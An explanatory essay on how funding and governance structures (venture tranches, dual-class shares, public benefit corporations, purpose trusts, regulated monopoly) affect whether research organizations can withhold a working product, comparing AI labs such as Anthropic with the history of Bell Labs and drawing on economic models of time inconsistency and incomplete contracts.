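# Funding structures that let research organizations withhold a product for years

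## What does it mean to withhold a product, and who pays meanwhile?

Many research organizations work for years before they sell anything. Meanwhile, funders pay for salaries, laboratories and computers in the hope of getting something back later, such as a share of profits, a useful technology or a cure. An organization's funding structure is the set of terms on which it receives this money, including who may vote, sue or withdraw if the wait gets too long. Telephone engineering, drug development and fusion power each have their own kind of funding structure. AI companies have added a less familiar case, in which the owner of a working product keeps it off the market.

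### Unready, unapproved, withheld by choice

An *unready product*, such as a fusion power plant, does not work yet, so there is nothing to sell. An *unapproved product*, such as a new drug in clinical trials, may work, but its maker cannot lawfully sell it until a regulator agrees. A *product withheld by choice* works and could lawfully go on sale, but its owner holds it back. Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, did this in 2026 with a model called Claude Mythos Preview. In its *Claude Mythos Preview System Card*, Anthropic attributed the decision to a large increase in the model's capabilities and said that only a limited set of partners would use it, for defensive cybersecurity.

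Withholding by choice is the hardest delay to sustain, because nothing outside the organization enforces it. An impatient investor in a fusion company can stop funding it but cannot order the sale of a reactor that does not run. In drug development, the law prevents both an impatient owner and its competitors from selling early. But when a product works and can lawfully be sold, its owner might have the revenue as soon as next month, and the people who decided to wait can usually reverse the decision themselves. This is one reason promises to go slowly tend to break down once they become expensive. A drug developer's ten years without a sale are therefore weak evidence that an AI company could withhold a finished model for even one year.

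These categories can overlap. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, quotes Anthropic as saying it eventually wants customers to use models of this class at scale, once it has safeguards that detect and block the most dangerous outputs. If those safeguards count as part of the product, the product wasn't ready. "Withheld by choice" still seems the better description, since the model ran, partners used it, and Anthropic made the decision itself.

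In June 2026 the federal government ordered Anthropic to suspend its two most powerful models for a time. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, a commentary, points out that such an order looks much like a voluntary pause from the outside, because the models are unavailable either way. But a voluntary pause would come before release and apply to the next model, whereas the order withdrew models that customers already had. An executive order issued the same month set out a framework for overseeing AI. In *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, Olaizola Rosenblat (2026) objected that the order did not make the framework mandatory. By October, Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, was calling the result a "de facto" licensing system, run under a framework that the administration had not published. The most powerful American models may in practice be becoming unapproved products, whatever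 their legal status.

### Who pays, and what they want back

Money for research without sales comes from seven main sources, and the payers differ a good deal in how long they will wait.

| Source | What the payer expects back | When |
|---|---|---|
| Monopoly profits | Better service or lower costs for the monopoly as a whole | No date, as long as the monopoly lasts |
| A rich parent company | Technology that the parent can use or sell | No date, but the parent sets a new budget every year |
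| Venture capital | Many times the original stake | Usually within about ten years, the ordinary life of a fund |
| Public share sales | A higher share price, sometimes dividends | No date, but holders can sell on any trading day |
| Endowments | Work that serves the donor's purpose | Never, in money |
| Grants | Findings and reports | At the end of the grant, often three to five years |
| Customers who pay in advance | The product itself | On the delivery date in the contract |

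The funding that can wait longest for a product comes from payers who have no choice. Bell Labs, the research arm of the American telephone monopoly, got its money largely from subscribers' telephone bills. Under *rate-of-return regulation*, a form of price control, a monopoly may recover its costs plus a fixed return on its capital, and subscribers who object to paying for research cannot switch to another provider.

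Venture capitalists buy part of a young company and make their money when the company is sold or lists on the stock market. An investor who wants 25 percent a year needs $1 million to grow to about $3 million after five years (1.25⁵ ≈ 3.05) and about $9.3 million after ten, so waiting five more years roughly triples the amount the investment must return.

Venture investors also tend to pay in *tranches*, parts of an agreed investment that fall due only when the company meets a stated milestone. If the milestone is a product launch, a company that postpones the launch does not get the money, so the investor can end the wait without a vote. Large corporate investors do this too. *Anthropic's S-1*, a page from the private-share marketplace Augment, puts Amazon's total commitment to Anthropic at up to $33 billion, some of it in tranches that depend on milestones.

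A public share sale brings in cash once. Zinner (2026) reports in *Anthropic After the IPO* that Anthropic expected to keep about $117 billion from its November 2026 offering and a private sale alongside it, and that later trading, which was between investors, did not change that sum. The daily share price still affects the company because it determines what staff shares are worth and how much the next stock sale would raise.

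An endowment is a fund that an organization invests to pay its expenses. It is slow to build and hard for anybody to take away. At a withdrawal rate of 4 percent a year, an institute that wants to spend $50 million annually and indefinitely needs $1.25 billion before it starts. Advance payments from customers are easy to collect, but they make it hard to withhold a product because the company owes its customers either the product or, in most cases, their money back.

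*Runway* is the time an organization can operate on the money it has. It is usually calculated by dividing cash by net monthly spending, so an organization with $120 million and net spending of $5 million a month has 24 months. If a company has sales, its runway also depends on whether it keeps selling. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) examined the filing Anthropic made before its share sale and found $131 billion on hand and positive cash flow for the first half of the year, so the company was not using up its cash. He also counted roughly $800 billion of commitments to buy computing power, about six times the cash. A company in that position can afford to hold back one model while it sells the others, but it could not hold back all of them for long.

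### Equity, votes and legal forms

*Equity* is an ownership claim on whatever a company earns, or is sold for, after it has paid its debts. A *control right* is the power to appoint directors, replace managers or approve a major decision. An ordinary share carries both, so the people who invest the most money also decide how long the research continues. Several legal devices separate equity from control.

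*Dual-class shares* give some owners more votes than their share of the capital. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes an extreme version, in which a company of the co-founders holds a single share with 50.1 percent of the general shareholder vote and no claim on profits. Business partners mostly hold shares with a full economic claim and almost no votes. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, cites data from the finance professor Jay Ritter showing that 41 percent of companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of stock, against about 10 percent over the previous four and a half decades. Ritter also found that dual-class technology companies beat comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points in their first three years, while those with one class trailed by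 2.4. Extra votes for founders evidently need not ruin the other shareholders, though the most promising companies may simply be the ones able to demand such terms. The votes protect the founders' wishes, which may include releasing a product quickly.

*Nonprofit control* means that a charity appoints the directors of a company that has investors. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, is the best-known case. It once combined this with a *profit cap*, which limited what an investor could receive and sent the excess to the charity. *Foundation ownership*, common in Denmark, is similar. A self-governing foundation, which nobody can buy, controls an ordinary company.

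A *public benefit corporation* (PBC) is a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose along with stockholders' interests. In Delaware, where many American companies incorporate, the directors of a conventional corporation may consider other people's interests only as far as doing so benefits stockholders financially, according to the law firm Cooley's note *Court holds Revlon duties don’t apply to PBC* (2026). The Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter requires a PBC's directors to balance the stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company's conduct materially affects, and the public benefit named in its charter.

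Directors of a public benefit corporation (PBC) have more freedom than other directors when a buyer makes an offer. In *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Ortutay, 2026), the Berkeley law professor Stavros Gadinis argues that Twitter's directors would have breached their duties by refusing Elon Musk's 2022 offer, even if they had thought him the wrong owner, because it was so far above their advisers' valuation. In July 2026, a Delaware court held that PBC directors need not maximize stockholder value when they approve a change of control, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Wachtell Lipton Discusses Delaware Chancery Decision on Public Benefit Corporations* (2026).

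But PBC law gives outsiders very little to enforce. A company's stated public benefit does not give its directors a duty to the public. Only stockholders can sue over how directors balance competing interests, and only if together they own at least 2 percent of the shares or, in a listed company, shares worth at least $2 million if that is less. A decision stands if the directors were informed and disinterested, unless "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve" it. The company must report on its public benefit to stockholders every two years, but it need not publish the report unless its charter or bylaws require that. Cooley notes that since 2020 a company has been able to give up PBC status without the supermajority vote the law once required. PBC status therefore allows directors to wait but does not oblige them to. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested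 that some investors might discount the stock because of this status. There is little experience to go on, because the listed PBCs that Ortutay names, including the eyewear seller Warby Parker and the insurer Lemonade, are far smaller than the AI companies.

In an ordinary trust, trustees look after property for particular people, who can go to court if the trustees neglect them. A *purpose trust* serves a stated aim and has no named beneficiaries. Delaware's statute, reproduced by the legal site Counsel Stack, allows such trusts and provides for an "enforcer", appointed by the trust's terms or a court, to hold the trustees to the purpose. The terms may also give one person the exclusive right to enforce them. A purpose trust therefore has no beneficiaries pressing for money, and few people are in a position to complain if the trustees do nothing. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which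 generally elects a majority of the company's directors, is a purpose trust, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023).

These forms determine who chooses the directors and what the directors may consider. None of them is a *release gate*, a body or rule that a product must satisfy before release.

### Who can force a release

The obvious pressure comes from investors, who can vote out directors or refuse the next tranche of funding. Those without votes can still sell their shares. Managers don't need a vote to influence a release because they run it. Gadinis told Ortutay that Anthropic's trust cannot make management's everyday decisions; trustees who disagree with those decisions have to go to the trouble of removing directors, and may not be able to remove a majority.

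Staff who hold shares have much of their pay tied up in them, and in a private company they may be unable to spend it until a sale or a listing. They can also leave for a competitor. Some also have formal power. By Mowshowitz's reading, Anthropic's founders and employees can overrule the trust if they act together.

A loan falls due whether or not the borrower's product is on sale. If the borrower cannot pay, the lenders may end up owning it. The Delaware case of July 2026 arose this way. MPower Financing, a public benefit corporation that helps international students pay for their studies, agreed to turn debt into shares, which would raise two lenders' combined stake from 25 percent to nearly 85 percent.

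A supplier can also be a creditor and a shareholder. Broadcom sells Anthropic computing equipment, offers it financing to help pay for the use of that equipment and, according to Zinner, bought about $1 billion of its stock in November 2026. Anthropic could request $20 billion in further financing from Google, subject to conditions, until Google bought about $10 billion of its stock, which reduced that amount to $10 billion. A supplier in this position has several ways to press for a release, and it profits from one through both equipment sales and the share price.

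Disappointed customers mostly go elsewhere, but the state is also a customer, and disappointing it is much more dangerous. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's risk factors include the end of humanity*, recounts how Anthropic refused to let the government use its models for any lawful purpose, a phrase that would have covered mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026 President Trump said he had directed federal agencies to stop using the company's technology, and the Department of War then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. A district court largely sided with the company in August, an appeals panel upheld the designation in September, and Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. The company warned investors that the dispute could lead other customers to delay or forgo purchases. The dispute was about limits on use rather than a refusal to release,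 but a government that wanted a withheld model could apply the same pressure. A government can also force a company to withhold a product, as this one did four months later when it ordered two of Anthropic's models off the market.

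## Why does a promise to go slowly need a structure behind it?

A research organization usually promises to go slowly when it has nothing to sell, so it gives up no revenue at first. Once a product works, keeping the promise means forgoing sales, and by then the founders may have changed their minds or lost control. Economists have studied this kind of promise since the 1970s, mostly in governments, and they explain how it can fail even when nobody is greedy, weak or dishonest.

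### A plan that was best at the start

*Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) gives the example of a flood plain. A government would prefer that nobody build houses there, so it announces that it will not pay for levees. If people believed this, they would build elsewhere. But they can see that once the houses exist, the government's best choice will be to protect them, so they build there anyway and the government pays for the levees. Patents pose the same problem. Once an invention exists, society would gain most by letting everyone copy it, but a government that allowed this would discourage the next inventor.

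This problem is called *time inconsistency*. A plan that is best when people make it stops being best later, even though their goals are the same and nothing unexpected has happened. People's early decisions depend on the policy they expect later. A planner at the start takes this into account, but one who chooses the later policy when its time comes treats those decisions as fixed, because people have already made them. The two planners agree only if expectations had no effect on the early decisions, or if those decisions did not matter. Kydland and Prescott stress that the later planner may weigh the entire future correctly, so shortsightedness is not the cause.

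Early on, scientists accept lower pay at a research organization, donors give it money, and officials see no need to regulate it, all because they expect it to show restraint. They have already done these things by the time a product works, and they can't be undone if the organization then breaks its promise to go slowly.

### What waiting costs

Suppose a company has a working product. Releasing it now is worth $300 million to the owner, and releasing it after three more years of research is worth $500 million, net of the research costs. To compare the two, the owner converts the later sum into today's money using a discount rate, which is the yearly return they require. At 20 percent, the later sum is worth 500/1.2³, or about $289 million, so the owner releases now. At 8 percent, it is worth 500/1.08³, or about $397 million, so the owner waits. The two choices are equal at about 18.6 percent.

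Even with the same product and the same forecasts, the decision to wait depends on the return the owner needs. A founder content with an 8 percent return may sell control to a fund that needs 20 percent, and the plan to wait then changes without anyone breaking a personal promise.

The impatient owner can also run into Kydland and Prescott's problem. Suppose staff and donors who expect a wait would accept lower pay and make gifts, worth $40 million in total. Ignoring the time between founding and product, a promise to wait is then worth 289 + 40 = $329 million, more than the $300 million from releasing immediately, and the owner can make it sincerely. Once the product works, the owner has the $40 million either way, so the choice is again between 300 and 289, and the owner releases. Staff and donors who foresee this offer nothing, which leaves the owner with $300 million instead of the $329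 million that a binding promise would have secured.

If breaking the promise would cost this owner more than $11 million in lost trust, concern for reputation is enough to make the promise hold without a legal structure. But that works only when the temptation to break it is small.

Now suppose that each year there is a 30 percent chance that a competitor takes the market and leaves the owner with nothing. The chance of still having a market after three years is 0.7³, or about 34 percent, which cuts the patient owner's $397 million to about $136 million, so even the patient owner releases the product rather than wait. If a beaten owner kept half the value, waiting would still be worth only about $267 million. If a beaten owner gets nothing, the patient owner waits only when the yearly risk is below about 9 percent. Patient money is therefore not enough when a competitor is close. *Prizes,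 Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), which models a race between AI labs, likewise concludes that a voluntary pledge on speed would not hold.

Finally, suppose that releasing now would do $200 million of harm to people outside the company, and that waiting would avoid it. Releasing now would then be worth $100 million to society as a whole, and waiting would be worth $136 million. Releasing now would still be worth $300 million to the owner, and waiting $136 million.

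| Situation | Release now ($ million) | Release in three years, in today's money | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% discount rate, no rival | 300 | 289 | Release |
| 8% discount rate, no rival | 300 | 397 | Wait |
| 8%, with a 30% yearly risk from a rival | 300 | 136 | Release |
| The same, with $200 million of public harm that the owner ignores | 300 | 136 | Release |
| The same, but the person in control counts the harm in full | 100 | 136 | Wait |

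The harm changes the decision only if someone with control counts it, and with a rival, that person must count at least 82 percent of it. The directors of a public benefit corporation might reasonably give the harm half weight. They would then compare 200 with 136 and release the product. Without a rival, the impatient owner would wait if just over 5 percent of the harm counted. A duty to consider the public can therefore change a close decision but still make no difference when there is a rival.

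These figures apply only if the rival's product is harmless. If it would do the same damage, waiting would avoid the harm only about a third of the time. Even an owner who counted all of the harm should then wait only if it exceeded roughly $478 million.

Shareholders may not stop a company from doing harm, even if they dislike the harm. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a chapter in the Harvard Law Review, draws on a theory by the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales about companies with many small shareholders. In their theory, a bidder offers a high price for the company and plans to raise profits by doing something harmful. Each shareholder knows that one small vote will hardly affect the outcome, feels little responsibility, and sells. Directors who want to keep their jobs may adopt the harmful policy before any bidder appears.

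### Why a contract cannot cover every case

A contract works well enough for a promise to wait until a set date, since anyone can check whether a company sold something before January 2030. But most promises of restraint depend on a condition, such as releasing a product only when it is safe, and it is very hard to define "safe" in a contract for a product that does not exist yet.

*The Costs and Benefits of Ownership* (Grossman and Hart, 1986) divides the rights over an asset into specific rights, which a contract lists, and residual rights of control, which cover everything else and belong to the owner. In one example, a publisher orders copies of a book from a printer, and the contract doesn't provide for a second print run. If the book sells unexpectedly well, whoever owns the press decides whether to print more. In an AI lab, the equivalent of the press is the model's *weights*, the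 numbers that training produces and that make the model work. Whoever controls the company that owns the weights decides every case that the founding documents left out, and these are likely to include the cases that matter most, because nobody foresaw them.

Suppose a rich company buys a research lab and promises to overrule its scientists only in an emergency. Grossman and Hart argue that an owner cannot make such a promise binding, because the owner holds the residual rights, which are by definition the ones nobody could specify in advance. Managers who expect interference put less into work that depends on being left alone. Giving the managers those rights would protect that work, but the company would lose control, so every allocation weakens one side's incentive to invest.

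In their model, the two sides can also renegotiate once the facts are known, and a party with a right may give it up for a payment. This makes a veto less reliable. In the example with a rival, immediate release is worth $164 million more to the owner than waiting, so the owner could offer much of that in exchange for consent.

### Giving control to people who cannot keep the profit

A veto is harder to buy if its holder may not keep the money. In 1980 the legal scholar Henry Hansmann used a similar idea to explain why nonprofit businesses exist. A nonprofit may earn profits, but it may not distribute them to the people who control it. Hwang and Lund's *Purpose and Nonprofit Enterprise* recounts how Hansmann applied this to hospitals, nursing homes and colleges, where customers struggle to judge what they are buying, a problem he called *contract failure*. Managers of these nonprofits could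 cut corners unnoticed, but they could not keep the savings as profit, so customers have some reason to trust them.

Glaeser and Shleifer (2001) asked why an entrepreneur would give up the right to profits. In their model, founders who choose nonprofit status give up some of the reward for cheating, which makes other people more willing to deal with them. A donor can rarely tell whether a lab delayed a product out of caution or because the product had bugs, and may be more willing to trust the lab if the people who control it gain nothing from a sale.

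Researchers dispute how far this trust is justified. Hwang and Lund point out that nonprofits also control brewers and furniture makers, whose customers can easily judge the product. They suggest that a sincere purpose can motivate managers and staff without shareholder oversight, and that having no shareholders removes a party that might redirect the mission. *Rethinking the contract‐failure theory* (2026) goes further and finds that nonprofits are not generally more trustworthy than other firms. The ban on distributing profits removes only one motive, and managers may still want high salaries or the fame of being first. When a charity controls an ordinary company, the ban also doesn't cover the company's investors or any staff who own its shares.

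In an abstract reproduced on LexBlog, Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter warn of the opposite risk, that self-appointed guardians of a mission can harm both the investors and the mission. They argue that this happened at the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's.

### Paying people through the failures

A structure that keeps owners patient may still fail if the people doing the research need quick results. *Motivating Innovation* (Manso, 2011) models a worker who can shirk, use a familiar method or try a new one in each of two periods. The new method is more likely to fail at first, but an early success shows that it is better than the old one.

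For example, a worker paid for each success might choose between a familiar method and a new one in each of two periods. The familiar method succeeds half the time, and the worker expects the new one to succeed 43 percent of the time. One success with the new method raises that estimate to 70 percent, and after a failure the worker can go back to the familiar method. Using the familiar method twice yields 1.0 expected successes. Starting with the new one yields 0.43 + 0.43 × 0.70 + 0.57 × 0.50, or about 1.02, so it is the better choice. But if the employer fires anyone who fails in the first period, starting with the new method yields only 0.43 + 0.43 × 0.70, or about 0.73, while the familiar one yields 0.50 + 0.50 × 0.50, or 0.75, so the worker chooses the familiar method.

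Manso finds that the contract that best encourages exploration pays nothing for early success alone and rewards success later. The contract may even pay for early failure when the new method is very likely to fail at first. A worker who fails and then succeeds earns more than one who succeeds and then fails. The employer must commit to these terms from the start, because a series of short contracts cannot reproduce them and in some cases cannot get the worker to explore at all. Job security helps if the main danger is that workers will stick to familiar methods, but the threat of dismissal can help if the danger is that they will do nothing.

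Ederer and Manso tested the idea in a laboratory game about running a lemonade stand. InformationWeek's *Pay-For-Performance Compensation Limits Innovation* reports that participants whose pay tolerated early failure and rewarded later success ended with the best location 80 percent of the time, compared with 60 percent for those on a fixed wage and 40 percent for those on ordinary performance pay. This supports the idea, though a laboratory game is very different from ten years of research.

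Manso's result applies most directly to unready products, where nobody knows whether the research will succeed. It applies less directly to a product withheld by choice, because that research has already succeeded. The part about the timing of rewards still applies, since a bonus for the first launch gives everyone on the project a reason to launch. Job security can help or hurt here because it protects a manager who wants to rush as well as one who wants to wait.

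### Five tests for any arrangement

These theories lead to five questions that apply equally to a telephone monopoly, a drug company and an AI lab.

1. *Who pays during the wait?* The payer's required return largely determines whether waiting looks worthwhile, as the owners at 8 and 20 percent showed. It also matters whether the organization already has the money. A funder who decides again every year is offering a series of short contracts, and researchers may doubt that it will tolerate an early failure.

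2. *Who can order a release?* This means whoever holds residual control, including anyone who can replace the person who formally decides. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Say No?*, distinguish the power to stop a release from the power to recommend stopping it. They ask companies to name the person who owns each decision and to show that someone has used the stop or tested it under independent observation. Until then, they regard the power to stop as a claim rather than a fact. This is a demanding standard for a young company, which may not yet have had anything to stop. Rosenbacke and colleagues would accept a plain admission of that.

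3. *Who gains from a release?* Shareholders are the obvious answer, but *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* argues that AI companies have guarded against them and neglected "superstakeholders", meaning staff and suppliers with a large stake in future profits. When OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and he was back within days. A decision-maker with nothing to gain can still lose to people who have a great deal to gain and whom the company cannot replace.

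4. *How hard is the rule to change?* Kydland and Prescott wanted simple rules, so that everyone could see when a government broke one. They also suggested that new rules take effect only after two years. In the example with a rival, suppose that the owner has promised to wait and that immediate release would always be worth $300 million until the better version was ready. If cancelling the promise takes one year, early release is worth 300 × 0.7/1.08, about $194 million today, which still beats 136. If it takes two years, early release is worth about $126 million, and the owner keeps the promise. The delay works without anybody having to be virtuous, although it would also hold up a change made for good reasons. AI companies' safety frameworks, the documents in which they explain how they will decide whether a model is too dangerous to release, are much easier to revise. Zhu (2026), in *Silent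 Revision*, traced 710 commitments through twelve revisions and found that 75 percent of the changes weakened or removed a commitment. By a strict standard, the companies' own accounts failed to identify 64 percent of the material changes; by a lenient one, 30 percent. A language model did much of the coding and no second person checked it independently, so the percentages are approximate. Some of the weakened commitments may also have been bad ones. Even so, a reader who relied on the companies' announcements would have missed much of what changed.

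5. *Who outside can enforce it?* Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored 16 companies on promises they had made to the American government. On protecting model weights from theft, the average was 17 percent, and 11 companies scored zero. The scores measure what companies disclosed, so some of them may have had good security that they never described. An outsider still had no way to tell a kept promise from a broken one. The right to sue helps only if the person who has it wants the promise kept. Anthropic's legal advisers say that the company itself and sufficiently large groups of its stockholders can sue to enforce its Long-Term Benefit Trust. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* observes that stockholders might well sue trustees who hurt the company, but presumably would not sue trustees who let it do something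 unsafe and profitable.

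## How did Bell Labs pay for decades of research, and why did that end?

Bell Telephone Laboratories (Bell Labs) opened in 1925 as the research arm of the American Telephone and Telegraph Company (AT&T). Its staff invented the transistor, and thirteen of its scientists had shared in seven Nobel Prizes, according to Physics Today's *Nobel Prize recalls bygone era of big industry science* (2009). AT&T was a regulated monopoly for most of that time. At the end of 1973, its local companies served about 82 percent of the country's telephones, according to the Justice Department. Telephone subscribers funded the laboratory in two ways.

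### From the telephone bill to the laboratory

AT&T owned all or part of 23 local telephone companies. It also ran the long-distance network and owned Western Electric, which made the equipment. AT&T and Western Electric each owned half of Bell Labs.

The first route was the license fee, a share of revenue that each local company paid AT&T in return for research, the use of AT&T's patents, and advice on engineering, finance and law. *Toward an Analysis of Telephone License Contracts and Measured Rates* (Buckalew, Czamanski and McDermott, 1979), a report for Maryland's regulator, traced the fee back to 1902.

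| From | Share of the local company's revenue | Reason for the change |
|---|---|---|
| 1902 | 4.5% | The first contract, which included rent on telephones |
| 1926 | 4% | Criticism of AT&T's profit on the fee |
| 1927 | 2% | Local companies now bought their telephones instead of renting them |
| 1928 | 1.5% | |
| 1948 | 1% | |
| October 1974 | A share of AT&T's actual costs, up to 2.5% | AT&T dropped the fixed percentage |

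In 1977 the fee averaged about 1.7 percent, or 17 cents on a $10 bill. The California Public Utilities Commission's *Decision No. 90362* (1979) reports that about 40 percent of the license costs came from Bell Labs, and that a Labs executive estimated roughly a quarter of this work was basic research. On those figures, less than 2 cents of the $10 paid for basic research.

The second source of funding was Western Electric, which paid Bell Labs to design particular products and recovered the cost in the prices it charged the local companies. In 1975 Western Electric provided 49 percent of Bell Labs' $656.5 million income and AT&T provided 34 percent, according to Physics Today's *Bell Labs executives express concern over antitrust suit* (1976). The local companies paid another 9.5 percent directly, and the government paid 7.5 percent.

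Bruce Hannay, the Labs' vice president for research, told the magazine that the fee paid for basic research because nobody could say how much of the cost of studying the physics of crystals, for example, belonged in the price of any one switchboard.

Research was a small part of Bell Labs. *Information Technology R&D* (1985), a report by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, put it at about 10 percent of the budget, counting only projects with no specific short-term benefit in view. Shortly before AT&T's breakup, Time magazine reported that the Labs had 22,500 employees and a budget of $1.6 billion. About 1,200 of those employees worked in research, so the famous science cost far less than the Labs as a whole. Most of the others designed equipment or planned the network, which meant researchers had colleagues who could turn a discovery into a product.

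The local companies and their subscribers paid for Bell Labs' work but had almost no control over it. As OTA points out, the companies could neither direct how Bell Labs spent their contributions nor withdraw. Their subscribers had even less say. AT&T had the residual control that Grossman and Hart describe over how the money was spent.

### How the cost got into telephone rates

State regulators set the local companies' rates, and the federal government regulated long-distance rates. Buckalew and colleagues describe three steps. The regulator valued the company's capital, chose a rate of return high enough to attract investors, and combined the two with operating costs to find the revenue the company could collect:

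allowed revenue = operating costs + (allowed return × capital base)

Suppose a local company has a capital base of $200 million and yearly operating costs of $80 million before the license fee, and the regulator allows a return of 6.5 percent. That rate is realistic, since EBSCO, a reference publisher, reports that the return at Pacific Telephone, AT&T's company in California, rose from 5.5 to 6.75 percent in the 1940s and 1950s. Without a fee, the company may collect $80 million for costs plus a return of 0.065 × $200 million = $13 million, or $93 million in total. With a fee of 1 percent of revenue, it needs 93/0.99, or about $93.94 million, of which $0.94 million goes to AT&T and shareholders still receive $13 million.

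In an ordinary company, shareholders gain a dollar for every dollar that managers cut from research. In the Bell System, a lower fee would have led the regulator to lower rates at its next review, so shareholders had little reason to ask for cuts.

The arrangement depended partly on outside scrutiny, because AT&T could have profited by keeping the fee and doing less in return. In 1925 it collected $30.2 million for services that cost it $26.5 million. Regulators and the public objected, and AT&T reduced the fee the next year.

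The Western Electric route earned shareholders more, because equipment became part of the capital base. If the price of a new exchange included $10 million of development costs, and the exchange lasted 20 years, subscribers would repay the $10 million gradually as depreciation. They would also pay 6.5 percent a year on the unpaid balance, for a total of about $6.8 million over the 20 years.

A regulator could refuse to count part of the fee as a legitimate cost. If the regulator in the example accepted only half of it, revenue would fall by $0.47 million and the shareholders' return would drop to about 6.3 percent. AT&T would still receive the fee, but as the main shareholder it would bear most of the loss. California's regulator also tried to limit the payment itself. According to a 1950 California Supreme Court decision, the regulator would let Pacific Telephone pay no more than $2.25 million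 a year without permission, about $250,000 less than the contract required. Citing that case in 1979, the California Public Utilities Commission acknowledged that it could keep the fee out of rates but could not stop Pacific from paying it.

This arrangement came under strain after 1974, when AT&T began to charge its actual costs. Pacific's payment doubled in two years, from $29.6 million to $59.3 million. Little of the increase came from Bell Labs, whose bill to Pacific rose only from $16.8 million in 1974 to $20.2 million in the year to April 1976. The rest covered AT&T's other services, or costs that the fixed percentage had not covered before. Regulators in Kentucky and Massachusetts refused to allow more than 1 percent in rates.

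California assigned two accountants to the question for two years. Bell Labs had charged AT&T $218 million for research and early development in the year to April 1976, and one of the accountants concluded that Western Electric should pay $153.9 million of that because the work led to products. He included nearly all basic research, because it had produced things like the transistor and the laser. AT&T's competitors, who had to include research costs in their prices, supported him. They complained that subscribers had paid about $7 million over two years for studies of office switchboards that competed with theirs.

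The commission thought both sides had gone too far. It decided that subscribers should pay for work of "direct and primary benefit" to them, even if the work might also lead to products, but not for the development of competing equipment. The rule is sensible but hard to apply to basic research, since nobody knows at the start who will benefit. The license fee had worked most smoothly while AT&T had no competitors to object to it.

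### From the transistor to the electronic exchange

*Resuscitating industrial research without monopoly money* (Riordan, 2010) describes how the transistor grew out of a failed experiment at Bell Labs. William Shockley's group had tried to make an amplifier from a semiconductor, a material that conducts electricity better than glass but worse than metal. When John Bardeen joined in early 1946, Shockley asked him to find out why the amplifier did not work. Bardeen suggested that electrons trapped on the semiconductor's surface were blocking the electric field. He and Walter Brattain studied semiconductor surfaces for more than a year, until a chance discovery in November 1947 led them to the first transistor.

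AT&T began selling transistor licenses to other companies for $25,000 each in late 1951, before the device was ready for use in a telephone exchange. According to PBS, Mervin Kelly, the Labs' president, expected the licensees to improve the transistor and also wanted to show an unfriendly government that AT&T shared its inventions.

The telephone network needed switches as well as amplifiers. In an electronic exchange, transistor circuits decide how to connect each call, as electromechanical equipment did before. AT&T opened its first large electronic exchange to the public in 1965, in Succasunna, New Jersey. By early 1976, 28 years after the discovery of the transistor, it had put into service the No. 4 Electronic Switching System, a much larger machine for the top level of the network. The machine cost Western Electric more than $400 million, including $150 million for development. Hannay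 told Physics Today that a company with a smaller commitment to research could never have managed it, though he was defending AT&T against a lawsuit at the time.

Much of this wait was unavoidable because the exchange was not ready. But AT&T also delayed some products that worked. *Resuscitating industrial research without monopoly money* (Butler, 2010), a reply to Riordan, draws on a history of Western Electric that Butler wrote with Stephen Adams. They found that AT&T often waited to introduce what Bell Labs had created. Butler explains that a monopoly could space out disruptive inventions to make sure they earned an adequate return. A typical AT&T product had a life cycle of about 20 years in the 1950s, but about six months by 1996, after twelve years of competition. The six-month figure comes from what people told the two historians, and AT&T's product range had changed since the 1950s,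 so the contrast may be exaggerated.

Depreciation probably gave AT&T another reason to wait, because the company spread the cost of equipment over 20 to 40 years. An exchange that cost $10 million and had a 40-year life would still be worth $6.25 million on the books after 15 years. If AT&T replaced it then, the company would have to persuade the regulator to let subscribers keep paying for the old exchange, or else take the loss. A new competitor would have no old exchange to write off, but AT&T had no such competitor in local service. The yearly risk from a rival, which was 30 percent in the last section's example and made even a patient owner release early, was therefore close to zero. The formula also gave AT&T a reason to replace equipment, since new equipment enlarged the capital base, so regulation alone didn't guarantee delay.

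AT&T's office switchboard business opened to competition before the breakup. Once customers could buy their own switchboards from other manufacturers, AT&T's share of the market fell from 100 percent to 24 percent in eight years. OTA attributes this at least partly to high prices and slow launches. The launches were slow partly because AT&T needed regulatory approval that its competitors did not, so some of the delayed products were awaiting approval rather than withheld by choice.

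AT&T's monopoly let it delay using new technology, but nothing required it to do so for the public's sake. The National Research Council's *Renewing U.S. Telecommunications Research* (2006) notes that AT&T adopted some of the Labs' inventions very slowly and others not at all.

### The breakup, Lucent and after

In the summer of 1974, William Baker, the president of Bell Labs, told a Senate subcommittee that breaking up the Bell System would destroy the laboratory. That November, the Justice Department sued AT&T for monopolizing telecommunications. The two sides settled in January 1982, and at the start of 1984 AT&T gave up its local companies, which became seven independent regional companies. AT&T kept the long-distance network, Western Electric and Bell Labs.

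After the breakup ended the license fee, AT&T charged its own divisions for research, using a formula based on their size, staff and revenue. Long-distance callers still paid for much of it, but they could now switch to MCI or Sprint. AT&T's management also began setting the research budget each year. According to OTA, the government's negotiators had accepted that basic research might shrink and expected competition to produce enough new technology to make up for it.

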